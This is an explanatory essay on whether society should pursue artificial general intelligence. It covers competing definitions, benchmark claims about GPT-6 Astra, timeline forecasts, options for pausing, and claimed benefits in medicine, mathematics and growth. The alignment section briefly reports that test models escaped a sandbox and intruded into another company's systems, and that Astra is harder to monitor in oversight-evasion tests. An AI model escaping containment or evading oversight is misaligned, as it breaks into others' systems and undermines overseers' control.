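# Should civilisation aim at artificial general intelligence?

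## What is AGI, and who is aiming at it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work that humans do. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or field. The program AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot draft a contract or plan a journey. Superintelligence would go further than AGI, greatly outperforming the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Fortune (2025) called the term vague and said it usually includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

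Some of the richest companies in the world say they want to build one or the other. Public debate about their plans focuses mostly on when they will succeed. Whether AGI is worth building is a separate question, and it is hard to discuss while people use the term to mean different things.

### Three definitions

The definition of AGI with the most money behind it is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it does most such work better than people and without someone steering each step, regardless of how it learned its skills or whether it understands anything.

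Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that this wording contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the definition leaves out care and ethical judgement. The threshold is also unstable, since a task that machines do cheaply may soon account for very little of an economy's value. Elsewhere OpenAI has described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked in reply which humans, and smarter at what.

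In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a different approach that grades a system on both performance and breadth. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must cope with a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "emerging AGI", the lowest level for a general system.

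Some definitions of AGI are based on how well a system can learn, regardless of what it can already do. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, considers a system AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that had the working knowledge of every profession but could learn nothing new might satisfy OpenAI's charter, but it would fail ARC Prize's definition. A machine that could learn any skill as efficiently as a human, but had not yet learned a profession, would meet only ARC Prize's definition.

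### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrates how much the choice of definition matters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company did not officially apply the label. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived".

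Huang offered no definition. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes a modest one he had used in an interview some months earlier, under which an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars would count as AGI. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

For the learning definition there is at least a relevant test. ARC-AGI-3 drops a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so that it has to explore, work out what the goal is and plan its way there. ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, how many actions the median successful player took. It then ran Astra through two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results:

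- With the standard harness, which offers every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%.
- With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, and so preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. In a run of this kind it also beat the human baseline for number of actions on 96% of levels.

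The higher figure was reported more widely, often next to a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is unsound because Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still about an eightfold increase.

OpenAI still has a case for its own harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. People, too, keep their memories between moves. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should also manage with the plain interface, and it did not conclude from either score that AGI had been reached. The games are small and closed, with fixed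 rules and goals, and the foundation wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

There is less evidence that Astra meets the charter's definition. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra better than its predecessor at long pieces of knowledge work, but worse by roughly the same margin on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Both tests cover far less than most of the work in an economy, so enthusiasts and sceptics can interpret the charter differently.

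DeepMind grades AGI by level. If ChatGPT was an "emerging" AGI in 2023, Astra easily qualifies as one now. Whether it is a "competent" one depends on how it compares with the median skilled adult over a wide range of tasks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but such gaps would show only that Astra doesn't match all human abilities, and matching them all is a stricter standard than DeepMind's.

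The sharpest objection came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his answer to Huang, in which he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But his first reaction to the model itself, which the forum user gleem reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that reports pointed to a genuine advance.

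Marcus has his own yardstick, a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Forrester complains, with reason, that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The bettors themselves say that four of the ten push to the limits of the most proficient humans, and reaching eight requires at least two of those four, so few people would pass.

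What AI systems can do matters more than whether they are called AGI. As of early October 2026, the leading systems can carry out long tasks inside ordinary software and contribute to research mathematics. OpenAI classes Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. The systems' reliability lags behind their abilities. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Astra still gave a false answer in 51% of the cases where it should have declined to answer (its hallucination rate), down from 92% for its predecessor.

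### A goal, a by-product or a forecast

Some companies are deliberately trying to build AGI. OpenAI's charter commits it to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told Fortune that "we wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence", chiefly to apply it to science. He has since handed leadership of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu (9to5Google, 2026), but continues to work on AGI strategy with Google's chief executive. On its website, Google DeepMind still describes AGI as where its work ultimately leads, and says it has "the potential to drive one of the greatest transformations in history".

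AGI could also come about as a by-product. A company that only wanted better coding assistants and office software might improve them year after year until they met someone's definition of AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has lately spoken in roughly these terms, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that people at OpenAI would rather speak of a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the principles he published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than OpenAI's charter did. Yet in June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) still listed "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as one of the company's three main aims, alongside an automated AI researcher and a faster-growing economy.

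People also talk about AGI as a forecast, something that is coming whatever anyone decides. Hassabis told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that it could arrive in four years or sooner. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment group SoftBank, promised President Trump at the White House that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, took this as a sign that AGI had become a political goal as well as a technical one.

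These ways of talking about AGI raise different questions. If AGI is a goal, we can ask whether it is wise, and the people who hold it can give it up. If it is a forecast, we can ask only whether it is right, and we often overlook that many of the forecasters are also the builders. If it is a by-product, the decision to examine is the everyday one to keep improving general systems, which nobody may ever have taken as a decision about AGI.

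Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Its *Personal Superintelligence* gives the company's vision as "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone". Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and dropped every reference to safety in the 2025 form. OpenAI said that it had rephrased the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it planned to pursue this mainly by attempting to build safe AGI.

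The pursuit of AGI involves very large sums. Information Age put OpenAI's valuation at more than $852 billion in September 2026, and Microsoft holds 27% of the company after investing $13.8 billion. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 specialised Nvidia chips, and that Huang said another 400,000 were coming. Marcus has called the whole enterprise "literally a trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. Investment on this scale also gives companies a reason to declare success, and Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

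### The options

A society has roughly four options. The first is to build AGI as fast as possible, on the view that delay means missing out on the benefits or letting a rival take the lead. Few companies say this outright, but competition can produce the same result without anyone choosing it. OpenAI was already worried in its charter about a race that left no time for safety precautions.

Civilisation can build AGI later, once certain conditions hold. Much then depends on what the conditions are and who checks them. OpenAI set one for itself in its charter, agreeing to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. Altman and Pachocki now favour an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that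 campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to bring about a pause now. In remarks to Fortune (2026), he called for the pause along with a turn towards "controllable AI tools".

The next option, which those tools suggest, is to build only narrower systems. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose many small expert models, in fields such as law and biochemistry, with a lightweight coordinating model that splits up a question and sends each part to the right expert. They expect the collection to approach the breadth of AGI as it grows. The boundary of this option is blurry because the charter defines AGI only by the work done, so a large enough collection of specialists could itself be AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, would drop the target altogether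 because they find it too contested to guide research.

Finally, a society can decide never to build AGI. Anyone who proposes a pause, however long, has to explain what would end it. To defend permanent refusal, they would have to argue instead that no safeguard would ever be enough, or that AGI would not be worth having even with good safeguards. OpenAI has rejected this option as neither possible nor desirable.

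### Alignment, existential catastrophe and expected value

The choice between these courses depends heavily on three ideas. The first, alignment, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Engineers train a modern model rather than writing its aims line by line, and then judge from its behaviour what it has learned, so it may surprise them. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model so far, but acknowledges that it is harder to monitor in tests of whether a model could evade oversight.

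An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter covers cases in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their societies. Unlike other disasters, even enormous ones, an existential catastrophe allows no recovery. The catastrophe probability is the chance that building AGI ends in one.

Expected value is a way of weighing uncertain outcomes by multiplying the value of each by its probability and adding the results. For example, a hypothetical project with a 90% chance of gaining 100 units and a 10% chance of losing 500 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which favours going ahead. If the chance of loss rises to 20%, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, which favours stopping. With AGI, people disagree about every number in the calculation, and some doubt that averaging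 is the right rule when one of the outcomes cannot be undone.

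## Does the date of arrival settle whether AGI is worth building?

An expected-value calculation needs the probability and value of each outcome. The date of AGI's arrival can change those numbers, for example by leaving safety researchers less time, but it can't replace them.

### Why desirability comes first

The case for asking about desirability first has three premises. The first is that predicting when something will happen doesn't show that it is good. Hydrologists might correctly predict that a river will flood a town in 2031, but that wouldn't make the flood desirable. The second is that AGI, unlike an asteroid, will arrive only if people build it, which requires companies to keep buying chips and hiring researchers, and governments to keep letting them. The third is that predicting your own conduct doesn't justify it. A man who says he will probably drive home drunk tonight may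 be right, but he hasn't given a reason for doing it.

The third premise is weaker for a single company than for civilisation as a whole. OpenAI can't choose what its rivals do, so it can reasonably treat their plans as facts and ask whether its own restraint would achieve anything. Civilisation has no rivals of that kind. Whether the companies and governments could ever act together is a separate question of feasibility. But Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, which separates feasibility from desirability, points out that a worldwide commitment not to build AGI would first need a compelling argument that AGI is undesirable.

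Some people in AI safety think all this is obvious. In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays on three propositions about AGI, two of them about when it would arrive. One critic complained that the fund had skipped the question of why anyone should pursue AGI. A reader replied that the critic was arguing for something people already accepted. The third proposition was about the chance that AGI developed by 2070 would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future. A serious risk of that would obviously be a reason not to build it.

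The reply is partly right. A high probability of catastrophe would count heavily against AGI, but a low one wouldn't show that AGI was worth building. That also depends on what AGI would be good for and whether something less risky could do the same job, and the fund had no proposition about either question.

### The decisions inside a forecast

Many of the most discussed forecasts that AGI will arrive soon come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using the AI for coding.

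Their simplest model starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers at the AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate is a factor of 2. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and he thinks an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

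The five-month doubling time depends on what people do, including how much companies spend on chips and how freely governments let them work. If a treaty or a slump in investment stretched it to ten months, the same calculation would give early 2030. The AI Futures Project now says its forecasts are for a world that goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Before August, its published notes implied an allowance for government slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none.

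Forecasts of when AGI will arrive shifted sharply in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urged companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown.

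In July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) set out a scenario in *AI 2040* in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this scenario but do not predict it. The ten-year delay comes entirely from political decisions. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, so it treats the arrival as more or less given but thinks people can choose the date.

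The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), reports a much later date, 2050. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median date of 2050 assumes that this happens.

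If AGI has an 80% chance of ever appearing, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is roughly 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which places that point in the later 2050s. This date is only approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions. The remaining 20% covers every way in which AGI might fail to appear, without distinguishing a world where it proved impossible from one where humanity decided against it.

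### How a forecast can help itself come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes itself true. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money until it does fail. A confident AGI forecast could work similarly. An investor who expects AGI in three years has a reason to fund the companies closest to it. The companies spend the money on data centres and researchers, progress speeds up, and AGI arrives sooner than if the investor had expected it in 2060. Governments that believe the forecast may relax their rules so that a rival country doesn't build AGI first.

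Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argued that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, and that policymakers have become eager to believe it too. For example, Masayoshi Son promised President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the launch of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which Son was helping to fund.

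Beliefs about AGI also affect who works on it and who forecasts it. Salvaggio notes that few students train for a career in something they think impossible or undesirable. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suspects a similar bias on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

It's hard to know how large the effect is, because nobody can rerun the past few years without the forecasts. Paying customers also attract investment, and money won't produce AGI if the methods don't work. A frightening forecast might slow development. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the group now campaigns for a different outcome. Either way, forecasters may change what they are forecasting, unlike astronomers tracking an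 asteroid.

### Where the date does matter

Alignment researchers will probably make more progress in twenty years than in two, so the probability of catastrophe depends partly on when AGI arrives. The date also affects who benefits, because the roughly 60 million people who die each year before AGI arrives can't gain from any medicine it makes possible. Some researchers use models to weigh these deaths against the safety gained from waiting and find the best launch date.

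Dates also matter for preparation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked which problems a society can leave until an aligned superintelligence can help. (An intelligence explosion is very fast, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does the work of AI researchers.) Some problems can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for instance, searching for drug candidates by hand today achieves little beyond the next few years.

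Other problems arrive before superintelligence could help solve them. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country, and would then control the later systems that might have helped to remove the group. In other cases, the chance to solve a problem comes before the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing to share power before either knows who will build superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it, because the expected share is the same but the gamble would probably leave it with nothing. They would have to agree early, since a country that had already won would have no reason to sign.

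People cannot leave the decision about whether to build superintelligence to superintelligence itself. They have to decide beforehand, when they know least about what they would be getting.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is young, a society can steer it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission worried a great deal about the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution became obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

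Both halves of the dilemma apply to AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that nobody may yet have imagined most of the technologies an intelligence explosion would bring. They also point out that some ways of influencing AI development will disappear. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for a company that crosses a red line, but that threat loses most of its force once AI does the research. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half of those researchers' labour, so that people can't keep putting off taking the change seriously.

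Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that are easy to correct. That supports keeping options open, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because nobody could correct an existential catastrophe. An early arrival makes the dilemma worse because people have less time to learn about AGI and still act on what they learn.

### Four people, two disagreements

Suppose that four people hold the following views:

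| | Worth building | Not worth building |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI in 2028 | Ana | Ben |
| Expects AGI in 2055 | Chloe | David |

Now suppose new evidence convinces all of them that AGI will arrive in 2028. Ana and Chloe would then agree about everything in the table, and so would Ben and David. Ana and Ben, who already agreed about the date, would still disagree as much as before. To narrow their disagreement, the evidence would have to be about something else, such as whether alignment methods keep working on more capable systems. If they disagree about how much the lives of future generations count, evidence may not help at all.

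The new date could still change Chloe's mind. Perhaps she supported AGI because she expected nearly thirty years of safety research first. Her real view would then be that AGI is worth building once it is safe, and she now has evidence that it may arrive before then. Kokotajlo's position is similar. He expects superhuman AI soon and wants the growth it could bring, but he said in Semafor's *View* that getting those benefits requires avoiding the risks, so he wants governments to delay it.

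Surveys also show that opinions about when AGI will arrive are separate from opinions about whether it is worth building. Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave similar median years for AGI, 2050 and 2047 respectively. But 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of the experts. That question was about AI in general, so it's only a rough guide to opinions of AGI. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that Salvaggio cites, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. Progress since then may have changed many minds about scaling without necessarily changing any about whether to pursue AGI directly.

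### Is there still time to ask?

If the November forecasts are right, that is a good reason to decide quickly whether AGI is worth building, but it isn't a reason to build it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would speed them up much. If nobody decides in time, the companies carry on, and the result is the same as if everyone had decided in favour.

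Several of the people who expect AGI soonest want to delay it. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported both positions in *Quickly, There's No Time* and added that such collective action would itself lengthen timelines. Weeks later, in *AI #197*, he argued that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good answer to what people should do with it if they managed to align it.

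A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can stop the companies from building AGI. If that were true, AGI would be unavoidable, but that wouldn't make it good. Knowing whether it was good would still be useful, because people prepare differently for something they want than for something they expect to harm them.

The short dates may also be wrong. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter and messier tasks than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could handle within OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Mowshowitz expects faster progress than Naam, but thinks a plan is bad if it works only when AGI comes in 2027, or only when it comes later.

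*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how the forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again during 2026. A government that shelved the question of whether to build AGI in 2025, because AGI seemed further away, would have had to take it up again within a year, with less time left to answer it.

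## What is the case for aiming at AGI?

People who want AGI usually hope it will bring cures, wealth, protection from other disasters, or a far better long-run future than humanity could otherwise reach. Some add that every year of delay means more deaths. These arguments all assume that people can keep AGI under control. Even if they can, each argument has another step that might fail.

### Faster medicine and science

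The best-known version of the medical argument is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience and now runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest in the conclusion. He dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. As well as analysing data, it would choose the experiments and direct robots or human technicians to carry them out.

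His argument has five steps:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are new methods, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. The main limit on the rate of these discoveries is the supply of talented, creative researchers.
3. Powerful AI would supply millions of such researchers, so the rate could rise at least tenfold.
4. Most other progress in medicine follows from these discoveries.
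5. Medicine could therefore make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

Amodei thinks this could bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150.

As evidence that talent is the limit, he points out that the same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists also knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. These examples are suggestive, but they are all successes. Repurposing CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, and nobody has counted the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory.

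The case depends most on its fourth step, from discovery to treatment. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on growing cells, testing on animals and running clinical trials. An AI that thought 100 times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks, but the drug would still take just over four years. The whole project would be about 2.5 times faster, and extra intelligence could hardly speed it up further.

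Amodei accepts that such limits exist and names five: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, so superintelligent physicists might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

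His answer to the physical delays is to run many projects at once. A thousand four-year projects run in parallel would all finish in four years. This is why he thinks a century of progress in ten years is possible, but doubts that anyone could manage it in one. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which worked well, in nine months.

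Those vaccines are a favourable example because the virus was so widespread that researchers could soon see which volunteers fell ill. A drug against ageing might take decades to show its effect, and Amodei concedes that scientists could double the human lifespan without yet knowing it. Researchers showed in 2012 how to make CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, but regulators did not approve a treatment that used it until 2023. Better drugs and laboratory models may well shorten trials, but so far that is mostly a hope.

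### What AI has done for science so far

If a lack of intelligence limits progress in any field, it should be mathematics, which needs no cells, patients or particle accelerators. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

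Many of these results remain unverified. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main ones came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error in one paper undermined two others that relied on it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

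Press accounts disagree about whether an outside group has vouched for OpenAI's mathematical results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed them. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because OpenAI had asked the group how to release the papers, and nobody could have refereed all 722 in the time available.

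Mathematicians could know from a Lean proof that a result is true without having a readable explanation of why. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

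Still, hundreds of probably correct results at three hours each are strong evidence that AI can speed up the thinking part of research. Some of this work is already useful to others. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI reported that researchers had built on its model's May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. But progress in mathematics is now limited by checking and understanding results, which still take human time.

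It is harder to judge how far the manuscripts count as evidence of AGI. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, which would be impressive autonomy. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own questions. If so, the published successes are weak evidence of how it would do on a problem that someone else needed solved.

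A smaller and more disputed example comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents picked out 3,500 and Anthropic narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes, similar to the one in CRISPR. Anthropic said an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

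Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had made the key discovery more than a year earlier. His team had also shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for coding and drafting, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

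Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, nobody yet knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. The agents saved some weeks of searching, and the slow laboratory work is still to come. If Mestre is right about the dates, science gained even less, because people had already found the system without agents.

### Growth, poverty and drudgery

The economic argument is that economies grow when they have more workers, more equipment or better ideas, and AGI would supply both labour and ideas. Companies could run as many copies of it as they could afford chips for. Output per person could then rise much faster than it does today, and societies could use the extra output to end poverty and spare people the work they dislike. This would require AI labour to produce things that people want, and those things to reach the people who need them.

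Software is a good place to look for the effect, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared the two groups around the time of adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

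Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the same developers started about 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. The drop was even steeper for the interactive agents, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases (Quartz, 2026).

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains in the chain, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that they replace each other badly. A standard formula shows what that implies. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the human work, both starting at 1, and suppose for illustration that they matter equally. Output is then

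Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. If A becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%, because H hasn't changed.

A supporter of AGI can fairly reply that AGI would do the human work too. It could review the code, test it and decide when to release it, so H would rise along with A and the ceiling would disappear. The study therefore shows that automating part of a job may achieve little, but not that automating all of it would. But Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, with no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, however many an AGI can release. Poor people's unmet needs are mostly food, housing, electricity and health care, which also require land, materials and working institutions.

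Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, for much the same reason. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is for poor countries' economies to grow by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Half of this growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so income would come close to China's level only at the end of that period. Population growth would delay this. Governments would also have to take the AI's advice, and he names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles.

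He is more hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Smallpox, which health workers eradicated worldwide in the 1970s, is a good precedent. A vaccine that people need only once is much easier to distribute than a treatment they need every time they fall ill.

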